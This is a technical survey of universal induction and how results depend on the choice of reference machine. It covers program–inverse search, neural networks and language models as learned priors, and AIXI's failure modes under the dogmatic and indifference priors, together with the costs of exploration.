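3. Put S'(x) into the first equation. This gives S(S'(x)) = x for every x that S can print.

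S' is thus an inverse of S that maps data directly to the model. For the doubling program, S' drops half of the string. The equation need not hold when S runs first, because several inputs may make S print the same string. If S removes leading zeros, it prints 11 for both 0011 and 11, and S' returns only the shorter input.

The derivation shows what S' has to do, but it doesn't provide a fast S'. Partial evaluation is useful for compilers, where the standard techniques guarantee a constant-factor speed-up, but replacing an exponential search with a direct calculation requires a much larger one. Potapov and Rodionov say that some methods can achieve exponential speed-ups, but not reliably, and that no algorithm can find the optimal specialisation in general.

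They search for S and S' together, rather than building a specialiser, and check whether S(S'(x_i)) = x_i for every string in the data. There are about 2^(l(S) + l(S')) pairs, regardless of the lengths of the models. With a 10-bit S and a 12-bit S', that is about 4.2 million pairs, more than the 2.6 million candidates in the separate search for 8-bit models. But if the models take 30 bits each, the separate search has about 11 trillion candidates, while the pair search still has 4.2 million. When another string of the same kind arrives, a single run of S' produces its model.

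### What the pair search found

Potapov and Rodionov tested both methods with combinators and a genetic search, as in their 2013 experiments. The new combinators included M, which repeats the expression after it (Mx → xx), and J, which rearranges four expressions (Jabcd → ab(adc)). In some tests the strings contained the digits 0 to 9, which the programs treated as ten unrelated symbols.

| Strings in the data set | Example | Separate search for models | Pair search: S | Pair search: S' |
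|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same string ten times | 11100101 | Exact but too long | W110010 | J(bMJK)T |
| A 0 followed by random bits | 0101101101010 | No exact solution | 0 | CK |
| Two equal halves | 00010001 | Solved | BBB(BM) | B(SJCK) |
| Mirrored digits | 159951 | Failed | B(S(BST))M | JKK |
| Third and fourth digits equal | 307718 | Failed | KBbW | BK |

The mirrored strings show how such a pair works. When the program JKK is placed in front of 159951, J takes the expressions K, K, 1 and 5 and rearranges them into KK(K51), which reduces to K. This leaves K9951, where K drops the second 9 to give the model 951. S then rebuilds 159951 from these three digits.

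For the random bits after a 0, the best S is the symbol 0, but each model is a patternless string of twelve bits. The separate search had to find all twelve bits for each string and never found an exact solution. The pair search only had to find CK, which removes the first bit.

The repeated string was difficult for a different reason. The shortest solution puts all eight digits into S and leaves the models empty, but the separate search stopped at S = 1110 with 0101 as the model of every string. Changing S alone makes all ten outputs wrong, so moving one more digit into S would have required the same change in all ten models at once. In the pair search, changing S requires only one matching change, in S'. That search found a seven-symbol S with the model 1 for every string, which is much shorter than the separate search's solution but still longer in symbols than the eight digits alone.

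On the strings with two equal halves, both methods found good solutions in only 25% of runs. The pair that the search found is also less general than "print the input twice". Applying the rules shows that S copies a block of exactly four digits and S' drops exactly four, so the pair doesn't work for doubled strings of any other length.

The pair search generally did poorly on strings of varying length. It failed on the set 00, 11, 000, 111, 0000 and so on, and on strings such as 1221333, in which every 1 stands alone, 2s come in pairs and 3s come in threes. It also failed on six-digit strings such as 491234 and 568485, where the first digit is the same as the last. Potapov and Rodionov say that some of these patterns may have rather complex programs in combinatory logic, and describe their method as far from efficient universal induction.

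The pair search did better on four of the five sets in the table, which is reasonable evidence that looking for an inverse can help. How much it helps is unclear, because the researchers built each set around one simple pattern, gave no running times, and reported a success rate only for the set with equal halves.

### A short inverse can be slow

The count of 2^(l(S) + l(S')) pairs implies that a short S' is easy to find. The model search itself, with S built in, also satisfies S(S'(x)) = x and is only slightly longer than S, since it adds a loop that tries every input. A search that ignored running time could return this program, and finding a model would then take as long as before.

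Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019), in *A theory of incremental compression*, developed a theory inspired by the pair search and proved a general result of this kind. For any compressible string x, the shortest inverse that matches the shortest program that helps to compress x has a length that grows at most logarithmically with the length of x, because the inverse can be a loop that tries all the possibilities. Their algorithm, ALICE, therefore allots running time as Levin search does, so that a short but slow inverse gains no advantage.

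If S is universal, the exact inverse doesn't exist, because it would have to find the shortest program for every string, which would make Kolmogorov complexity computable. Potapov and Rodionov (2018), in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, accept this limit and propose specialising the search only partially. The specialised program still searches, but it uses the data to decide what to try.

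They tested the idea on numerical problems. One neural network learned to give the solution directly. Another learned to combine two candidate solutions into a better one, and a genetic algorithm applied this second network repeatedly. The direct network never learned to solve systems of linear equations with five unknowns well. The genetic algorithm with the trained network needed only a few rounds, far fewer than an ordinary genetic algorithm, although its final answers were slightly less precise on average.

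Both networks did badly on problems outside the range of their training examples. In one task the right answer was −b/(2a), and the networks had memorised answers for the training values and interpolated between them instead of learning to divide. The doubling program, by comparison, works for any input. A trained inverse may be fast but reliable only for data like its training data.

### What splitting loses

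The sixteen strings with two equal halves were 00000000, 00010001, 00100010 and so on to 11111111. Their models are the numbers from 0 to 15, in order. The representation uses 64 bits for these models, but a short program could count from 0 to 15 and print each number twice. After the first ten strings, this program would predict 10101010. The representation only implies that the next string has two equal halves, which leaves sixteen possibilities. Potapov and Rodionov recognise this problem and note that if the models were really independent, nobody could predict the next one.

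If someone had shuffled the strings, ignoring their order would be right, and the single best S would approximate the sum over all shared models in Solomonoff's formula for unordered data.

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) give an exact condition for when such a split makes the total description no longer, up to a constant. They study strings linked by cause and effect, such as texts copied in part from one another. The complexity of all the strings together equals the sum of each string's complexity given its direct causes, up to a constant, if and only if those causes account for everything a string shares with the strings it didn't influence. For a representation, S is treated as the common cause, so the data strings must have nothing in common beyond S. It must also be possible to work out S from the data, or S would contain information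 that isn't needed to describe the collection.

A long shared passage can contain little shared information. In an example from Janzing and Schölkopf, two people write down the same 1,000 bits, which are the first binary digits of π. A short program prints those bits, so putting them into S saves only the length of that program for each further string.

The opposite problem is harder to fix, because strings can share a lot of information that no S of the right size can hold. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (Milovanov, 2015) measures the loss as the length of the description with a shared model minus the complexity of the whole collection. The loss is zero for two patternless strings of 2,000 bits that begin with the same 1,000 bits but are otherwise unrelated. S contains the common part, each model contains the other 1,000 bits of its string, and the total of 3,000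 bits equals the complexity of the pair.

Another example is a line and a point on it, in a geometry where each coordinate is one of 2^1000 values. The line v = su + t takes 2,000 bits, for s and t, and the point (u, v) also takes 2,000 bits. Given the line, u determines v, so the two together take only 3,000 bits. They share 1,000 bits of information, like the pair with the common beginning. However, as *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) explains, no 1,000-bit string contains what they share. Milovanov derives a bound which implies that any 1,000-bit S gives a total of at least about 3,667 bits, ignoring small logarithmic terms. To bring the total down to 3,000, S needs about 2,000 bits, which is enough to contain the whole line, so S is then hardly a shared representation.

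To address losses like the one in the counting example, Potapov and Rodionov suggest adding a second layer, which takes the models from the first representation as its data and could capture the fact that they count upwards. Building the layers one after another takes little computation, but the first layer that looks best by itself may hide a pattern from the second. Choosing all the layers together avoids this problem but requires the long joint search again. As a compromise, they propose keeping several candidate models in each layer and dropping those that fit badly with the layers above and below.

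The same choice arises in ALICE. The simplest version accepts the first program and inverse that shorten the data, then starts again on what is left. If three steps each require a pair with a total length of 20 bits, the search covers about 3 × 2^20, or three million, candidates. But the first pair it finds may lead to a dead end. The full version continues to consider other pairs, and Franz and colleagues prove a time bound for it that grows exponentially with the combined length of all the pairs, which gives 2^60 in this example.

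## Neural networks as learned priors over programs

Training a neural network is another way to extract what many data strings have in common. The network stores it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a readable program. If the strings are the outputs of random programs run on a reference machine, the network should learn to predict them as a universal predictor based on that machine would.

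Suppose 1,000 training strings begin with x and 800 of them continue with a 1. Predicting a 1 with probability 80% then gives the lowest total log loss. If a universal machine U printed the strings from coin tosses, the share that continue with a 1 approaches P_U(x1)/(P_U(x0) + P_U(x1)) as the number of strings grows, which is Solomonoff's rescaled prediction. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore make this prediction without running any programs. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new string only through that string's earlier symbols.

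### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with BrainPhoque, a variant of Brainfuck that accepts every string of instructions as a valid program. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Limits like these make the prior computable, and the researchers proved that it approaches the exact universal prior as the limits grow.

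Most random programs print nothing of interest. Choosing each instruction based on the previous two, instead of giving all seven equal chances, produced 137 times as many interesting programs. This changes the prior, but Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the new prior also belongs to some universal machine V. The proof requires that the new probabilities be computable, that every finite program have a positive probability, and that this probability shrink to zero as a program gets longer.

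V decodes its random bits into BrainPhoque instructions, using shorter codes for more likely instructions, and then runs them. A program of ten instructions takes about 28 bits if all seven possible instructions are equally likely, but 20 bits on V if each instruction in the program has probability 1/4. Özkural described learning a guiding distribution as an implicit change of reference machine. By the theorem, this description is exact under these conditions.

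The study compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next: a plain version, a more elaborate version (the LSTM), and two with an added stack or tape. The fifth was the Transformer, which can look back at all earlier symbols and is the basis of most language models. The largest network had 4.7 million weights, and each network trained on up to 64 million strings.

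One test used a simpler source, which generates bits whose probabilities depend on a varying number of the bits before them. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the ideal Bayesian predictions for this source exactly. After training on the source, the large Transformer and the large LSTM predicted as well as this algorithm. The networks with a tape were among the worst, although the tape made them more like a Turing machine.

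Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the output of random programs, but their loss has an upper bound. If a program of probability 2^(−30) printed a string, the ideal predictor loses at most 30 bits on it. All the networks trained on BrainPhoque's output had an average loss below this kind of bound. The ideal loss may be lower still, because other programs may print the same string, so the test doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal predictor.

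Grau-Moya and colleagues then gave these networks 15 new tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The Transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. Transformers trained on strings of at most 256 symbols also failed on strings of 1,024, while LSTMs did much better. The likely cause is the way Transformers encode positions beyond those in training.

### What depends on the generating machine

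The convergence proof holds for every universal machine, but a network learns the prior of the particular machine that generated its training data. The Transformers' limited success on the new tasks may therefore depend on how easily BrainPhoque can express those tasks.

Learning from samples also removes most of the protection that the invariance theorem provides. A network can learn what an interpreter does only if some of the random programs contain one. The shortest Brainfuck interpreter for Brainfuck in Tromp's table takes 1,269 bits, so random input would contain it about once in 2^1,269 attempts, and the training set has only 64 million strings, or about 2^26. In practice the network learns from short programs, and the machine's basic instructions determine what those programs can print.

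Grau-Moya and colleagues used BrainPhoque throughout, but there is some evidence from simpler sources that changing the generator changes the prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with a coin whose bias changes at hidden moments. Two sources chose these moments in different ways. A network trained on one source predicted that source almost as well as the exact Bayesian algorithm for it. Both the network and the algorithm did worse on the other source.

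In *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define the interestingness of data as the expected future progress in compressing it. Their experiments use three very different universal machines: Brainfuck, a tag system that rewrites strings, and the cellular automaton Rule 110.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) keeps U fixed but trains a second network, the generator, to write the programs. In each round, the generator writes a batch of programs, U runs them, and the first network learns to predict their outputs. The generator receives a reward when the first network makes progress, so it learns to write programs that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also trains on its existing programs to avoid forgetting them, and on mutated copies to find new ones. By the theorem about V, a generator that gives every program a nonzero probability in effect changes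 the reference machine as it learns. The aim is to test whether the resulting predictor does well on natural data without training on any.

### Language models as approximations

Language models learn from human text, and most of it did not come from running short programs. According to Young, two papers from 2025, one by Young and Witbrock and one by Wan and Mei, nevertheless treat these models as approximations of universal induction. Genewein and colleagues give the general argument:

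1. Training minimises log loss, so the best possible model predicts like a Bayesian mixture of the processes that produced the text.
2. These processes are varied, and some of them, such as those behind computer code and mathematics, follow complicated algorithms.
3. To predict the text well, the model must learn many such algorithms and work out from the text so far which ones apply.
4. As the data and the model grow, the mixture approaches a universal prior.

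The last step is the weakest, because no collection of human text covers the outputs of all programs. Genewein and colleagues accept that a gap will always remain, but they see an advantage in using text because nobody has to choose a machine. The text favours patterns that matter to people, and there is no particular reason to expect BrainPhoque to favour them.

Some of the best evidence comes from compression. Genewein and colleagues report that models trained only on text compressed a gigabyte of images and a gigabyte of audio. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, did this better than file formats designed to compress images and audio.

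| Compressor | Images, % of original size | Audio, % of original size | Images, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |
| Text-trained Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| PNG, an image format | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |

The last column is a two-part description length, which includes the model's 140 gigabytes. Compared with PNG, Chinchilla saves about 0.14 gigabytes per gigabyte of images, so it would need about a terabyte of images to make up for its size. On a reference machine that already contained Chinchilla, only the 48% would count. Whether the model is a good compressor therefore depends on what is built into the machine.

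Wan and Mei's evidence, as Young recounts it, is that further training improved their models more when it used examples the models had predicted badly than when it used ones they had predicted well. Young explains this as a larger Bayesian update. But a low probability doesn't always lead to learning. If every machine in a hyperprior gives a string probability 2^(−100), all their weights fall by the same factor and later predictions stay the same. Ordinary neural network training also makes larger changes when the loss is high, so we would expect Wan and Mei's result even if the models had nothing to do with universal induction.

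*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weights programs by 2^(−|p|). A compressor that only counts recurring symbols can shorten a repetitive text, but it can't shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. Language models also depart from Bayesian prediction. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecast should have no predictable drift under its own probabilities. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence supports the view that large models learn a very broad prior, but it doesn't show that this prior is close to any P_U.

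### Background knowledge as part of the machine

Chinchilla's two scores differ only in whether the machine already has the model. In the scheme of Ebtekar and colleagues, this kind of background knowledge goes on the oracle. Let P_q(x) be the probability that U prints x when it runs a random program with the string q on the oracle. Suppose a rival predictor has code p. Their limit on the rival's advantage then takes this form:

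total loss using P_q ≤ total loss of the rival + log2(P_{p,q}(x)/P_q(x)) + a constant,

where P_{p,q} is the prior when the oracle holds both p and q. The logarithm is the number of bits that adding the rival's code to the oracle would save on the data x. The constant depends only on U.

The proof takes three steps.

1. With p on the oracle, a fixed short program can run the rival. P_p(x) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x.
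2. A program can ignore q, so P_{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of P_p(x).
3. The rival's advantage over P_q is therefore at most log2(P_{p,q}(x)/P_q(x)), plus a constant.

If the rival's code contains the results of the next 1,000 coin tosses, it can beat P_q by about 1,000 bits. If its code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, the logarithm is close to zero. A bound based on the length of the rival's description would allow a loss of a million bits in that case, so the new bound is much tighter.

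For a trained network, q could be the training data or the weights. If the weights are on the oracle, a short program can run the network, so the ideal predictor P_q loses at most a constant number of bits more than the network on any data. The network may still predict much worse than P_q.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that networks may be biased towards short programs before training. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a narrow network can also compute. Random weights that fit the data are therefore likely to compute such a function. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, but it is still unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs.

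Some bias of this kind is necessary even for networks trained on random programs. There are about 10^315 strings of 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17, and training covers at most 64 million of them. As with the unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, the data alone don't restrict the rest. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the success of such networks on new strings can't come from the synthetic data alone. The learned prior therefore depends on the network's design and the training method as well as on the machine that printed the data.

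### What the ideal offers machine learning

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg doubts that it can serve as one for machine learning. Since every computable approximation loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns, the theory gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another.

Putnam's construction also works on a network trained on BrainPhoque. If the next symbol is always the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/17, so the network loses at least four bits on every symbol. A fairly short program can print this sequence using the training code, a random seed and the rule for choosing symbols.

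Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal is little better than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. One of his examples is a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed 2^(−C), where C is a complexity measure based on a standard compression method. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees no benefit in treating the result as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. He thinks researchers should ask which data this particular bias suits and where it fails.

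Ebtekar and colleagues propose their bound as a target for general-purpose AI systems, at least when a system has much more computing power than its rivals. This target is more specific than "include many hypotheses", but it doesn't identify which feasible system would come closest, so Sterkenburg's objection still applies to that practical question.

The theory is more useful for working out where a predictor's errors come from. Genewein and colleagues divide the expected loss into the randomness of the source, the extra loss from having to learn the source with a universal prior, and the gap between that prior and the network. A better reference machine reduces the learning loss, while a larger or better-trained network can reduce the gap. Nobody can measure the learning loss and the gap separately for real text, since that would require the exact prior.

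### Does training update the machine?

Training affects predictions similarly to Solomonoff's update. A trained model gives familiar patterns a high probability, so they take few bits to encode, just as a new primitive shortens the programs that use it. In hierarchical Solomonoff induction, learning from a data set is exactly equivalent to replacing one universal machine with another.

However, a finite network by itself is not a universal machine, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol. The large Transformer in the BrainPhoque experiments had six layers, while the programs ran for up to 1,000 steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result that a Transformer can simulate a machine with a fixed, finite memory using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But some programs run for arbitrarily long between one symbol and the next, and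 no fixed network can reproduce all of them.

A network that never gives a symbol probability zero can print any string, so it is surjective in Young's sense. It isn't optimal, because an optimal prior couldn't keep losing four bits per symbol on the computable sequence built to defeat it. It also doesn't have a prefix for every other machine. The nearest equivalent is a prompt, text placed before the data to steer the model. Genewein and colleagues explain that a prompt can steer an ideal Bayesian predictor towards any single task that had a positive probability in training, but not towards a task outside the training distribution.

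Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation per answer, and adding an external memory can make the whole system universal. Training then influences which programs the system can express easily, and memory and running time determine which it can express at all.

The clearest case is the generator that Cowsik and colleagues train, because training changes only the programs' probabilities, and U still runs every program. If the generator gives every program, whatever its length, a nonzero probability, each round of training replaces one universal machine with another. This is close to Solomonoff's plan, with a neural network as the guiding distribution. A network that predicts the data directly is better described as a fast but partial copy of a machine's prior.

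## When predictions guide actions

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so a predictor sees the same data whichever reference machine it uses. But an agent that acts on its predictions partly chooses its own data. Someone who avoids a restaurant because they expect it to be bad never learns whether they were right. For such an agent, a difference of a few bits in program length between two reference machines can permanently affect what it does and learns.

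### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent based on universal induction. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the actions and results so far. AIXI's prior is a universal mixture of environments,

ξ = Σ w_ν ν, where w_ν = 2^(−K_U(ν)),

so an environment with a short description on U counts for more. Up to a constant factor, ξ also describes what U prints when it reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another.

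A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Its value in ν is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although other agents can earn more in particular environments. The paper adds that the choice of a universal prior is not arbitrary. That is a fair description of the prior's general form, but someone still has to choose the reference machine U.

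### Good forecasts, poor choices

Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns from experience to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. It doesn't generally learn what other actions would have led to.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows the effect in a much smaller agent with two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 1/2. Lever B gives 0 at first, but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step i. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never switching, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to it switching at step i. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%.

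There is a 1/4 probability that B already pays at step 0. Trying it once and then keeping the better lever is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pulling A, so the agent should explore. But if it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent pulls A forever. If B starts to pay at step 150, the agent earns half of what it could from then on, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

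Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI has this problem on every universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof, in which AIXI eventually stops exploring and the environment then changes. After that, AIXI's value stays 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The limit on total log loss still holds for AIXI's forecasts, but it only limits how often the data surprise the agent, and an agent that never pulls B gets no data from B to be surprised by. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, and they construct two machines to show how badly it can behave.

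### The indifference prior

The first machine makes all policies look equally good to an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads m bits of its program as a mask and runs the rest on U. If bit t of the mask is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at step t before passing it on.

1. On random input, each mask bit is a coin toss. U therefore receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent chose.
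2. The machine uses each mask bit only once, so past results give no clue about whether it will flip the next action.
3. The probabilities of the first m observations and rewards are therefore the same for every policy.
4. All policies have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

The machine is universal because a mask of m zeros leaves all actions unchanged. These zeros are its interpreter for U, so the interpreter is 1,000 bits long for an agent that lives for 1,000 steps. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The ties disappear if the agent lives longer than m steps.

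### The dogmatic prior

The second machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, and it needs a much shorter interpreter. The construction uses a computable policy π, such as "always pull lever A", and a reward threshold ε, here 0.001. A machine D with the required prior first reads ten bits.

- If all ten are 0, D runs the rest of the program as U would.
- Otherwise, D does the same only while the agent follows π. After the first action that departs from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".

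The proof compares following π with departing from it.

1. While the agent follows π, both kinds of program give the same probabilities to everything it sees. No evidence can shift weight from one to the other, so the odds that a departure leads to hell stay at 1,023 to 1.
2. Following π has the same value under D as under U. Suppose this value is above 0.001.
3. Departing from π earns nothing with probability 1,023/1,024, and at most 1 otherwise. Its value is therefore at most 1/1,024, or about 0.00098.
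4. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as π's expected value on U stays above 0.001.

D's interpreter for U consists of ten zeros. For other thresholds, the interpreter takes about −log2 ε bits.

Ten bits are almost harmless to a predictor, since they add at most ten bits to the total log loss and about 3.5 to the bound on the squared errors. But they could make AIXI lose nearly all of the reward forever. If lever A gives a reward of 0.002 and lever B gives 1, AIXI with this prior keeps pulling A.

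The weather machine with a hundred built-in days of rain also made a confident false forecast, but the first dry day refuted it. A single observation could refute D's false forecast too. If the agent ever departed from π and then received any reward above 0, that reward would rule out all the programs that lead to hell, and D would agree with U from then on. But AIXI never departs from π, so it never tests the forecast.

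This can happen even in a simple guessing game. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with a prior that enforces π earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing earns 1/2.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a machine whose interpreter for U is zero bits long. The machine is designed to make AIXItl fail. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that uses a policy only after proving that the policy doesn't overstate its expected reward. Before each output, the machine spends some time looking for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. If it found one, it would print an impossible reward. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, so its outputs always match U's. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't rule out the impossible reward and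 never approves any policy.

### Intelligence scores

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. In the notation above, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the value of π in ν. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the score and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter show what can happen if they don't.

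If we keep the score fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior, AIXI can imitate a policy that does almost as badly as possible, so its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the score. Let a be AIXI's first action, and put 99% of the score's weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best policies score at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, a policy that always does nothing scores close to the maximum.

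Another claim for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment where, once their actions first differ, the policy receives a reward of 1 forever and the rival receives 0 forever.

### A machine for a practical test

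Using the Legg–Hutter score requires choosing a machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs, ran each one as an environment for the agent under test, and averaged the rewards. They expected the choice of machine to influence the results, since a language like Lisp would favour environments built from lists and a language like Prolog would favour those built from logical rules. They also considered a complex machine that resembles the real world, which would make each kind of problem about as common in the test as in life, but it would have been much harder to build.

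They chose Brainfuck because it is simple and easy to sample from. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, put the agent's past actions on the input tape, and limited each environment to 1,000 computation steps per action. One bit of each program determines whether the sign of all rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

In runs of 100,000 steps, six agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from random actions in last place to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, in first. The results were similar when the tape had 2, 10 or 20 different symbols instead of 5, and when the reward and observation swapped places. This is evidence that small changes to the machine have little effect on the test's results. But all the versions used Brainfuck, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that one machine is only one data point.

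They also suggest that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if they could practise on sample environments first. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample, because an AIXI with that prior also follows π during practice as long as its rewards stay above the threshold.

### Are these machines unnatural?

Ruling out such machines requires a criterion, even if nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but Hutter's suggestion that natural machines have short interpreters for each other doesn't clearly exclude D. In the table below, K(U) is the length of the shortest interpreter for U written for U itself, and the right-hand column omits a small constant.

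| Bad machine | Bits it needs to run U | Bits U needs to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π and threshold ε | −log2 ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) |
| Machine that checks arithmetic | 0 | K(U) + the length of the rules of arithmetic |

Lambda calculus can interpret itself in about 210 bits. If the policy π is as simple as "always pull lever A", U might need only a few hundred bits to run D. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to need about that many bits to run one another.

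A perfect criterion would exclude the machines that make AIXI fail drastically, but it would solve only part of the problem, because Orseau's result applies to every universal machine, natural or not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may never come to act optimally.

### The price of exploring more

Another reply is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value still possible from where it is. In the weaker version, only the average shortfall has to shrink to zero. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weaker standard, but Orseau's result shows that it doesn't. Building on Orseau's work, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) showed that a similar agent with added exploration can meet it in deterministic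 computable environments, for some ways of discounting later rewards. (No computable agent can.)

Later designs include BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough, and Thompson sampling, which samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. These agents overcome a dogmatic prior because they eventually depart from π and find that doing so is not disastrous. Their long-run guarantees hold for every U.

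The cost is that they must also try things that really are terrible. Cohen and colleagues prove this as follows.

1. Suppose an agent often has the chance to do something, such as pressing a certain button, but does it only n times.
2. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the button has had n presses, and gives the maximum reward forever after the next press.
3. The agent sees the same data in both environments, so it never presses the button again in either, and it misses the maximum reward in the second one.
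4. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep trying everything it keeps having the chance to try.

If each attempt at something has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and this chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only by losing the ability to get itself destroyed, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They assume that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, but the result also holds without this assumption for all the known asymptotically optimal agents.

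*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step is asymptotically optimal, because no action can help it afterwards. Cohen and colleagues therefore find it reasonable that AIXI sometimes stops exploring.

One proposed agent, Mentee, lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the exploratory actions. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it asks falls to zero over time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. A mentor who departed safely from π would also correct a dogmatic prior. But the guarantee means little if the mentor performs poorly, and someone has to provide a mentor who explores safely.

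### Learning a machine that suits the agent

Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, propose learning a good machine instead of compensating for a bad one. They treat Occam's razor as an instruction to the designer to look for a machine on which simple programs work best, because not every machine has this property.

In the basic version, each program p has a return R(p), such as the reward it earns as a policy in some environment. A machine U generates p with probability 2^(−l_U(p)), where l_U(p) is the program's length. The aim is to find a machine whose randomly generated programs have a high average return. Ideally, each update would make a program's new probability proportional to its old probability times its return.

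The method is a generalised form of expectation maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between two steps.

1. Run programs on the current machine U and weight each one by its probability times its return.
2. Find a machine U' on which the weighted average length of the same programs is shorter, and replace U with U'.

Such a replacement always raises the average return. To see why, let q(p) be the weights from step 1, scaled to add up to one. The new average return divided by the old one is

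Σ q(p) 2^(l_U(p) − l_U'(p)).

By Jensen's inequality, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is at least Σ q(p)(l_U(p) − l_U'(p)), which is the drop in the weighted average length. If the average length falls by one bit, the average return at least doubles. The designer can check this without running any programs on U', since only their lengths on U' matter.

Nobody can compute these sums over all programs, so in practice the method would use a sample, which can include programs that people have written. Sunehag and Hutter suggest turning useful routines from the best programs into single instructions. This resembles the learned libraries described earlier, except that the reward determines which routines matter.

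### Can early mistakes become permanent?

With exact updates, an early mistake is reversible. Suppose policy A has a true return of 0.4 and policy B has 0.8, and they start with equal probability. If bad luck swaps their measured returns for the first ten rounds, the odds reach 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. Ten rounds of correct measurements make the odds even again, and further rounds favour B. Sunehag and Hutter also note that the procedure can change direction if the most rewarding actions change.

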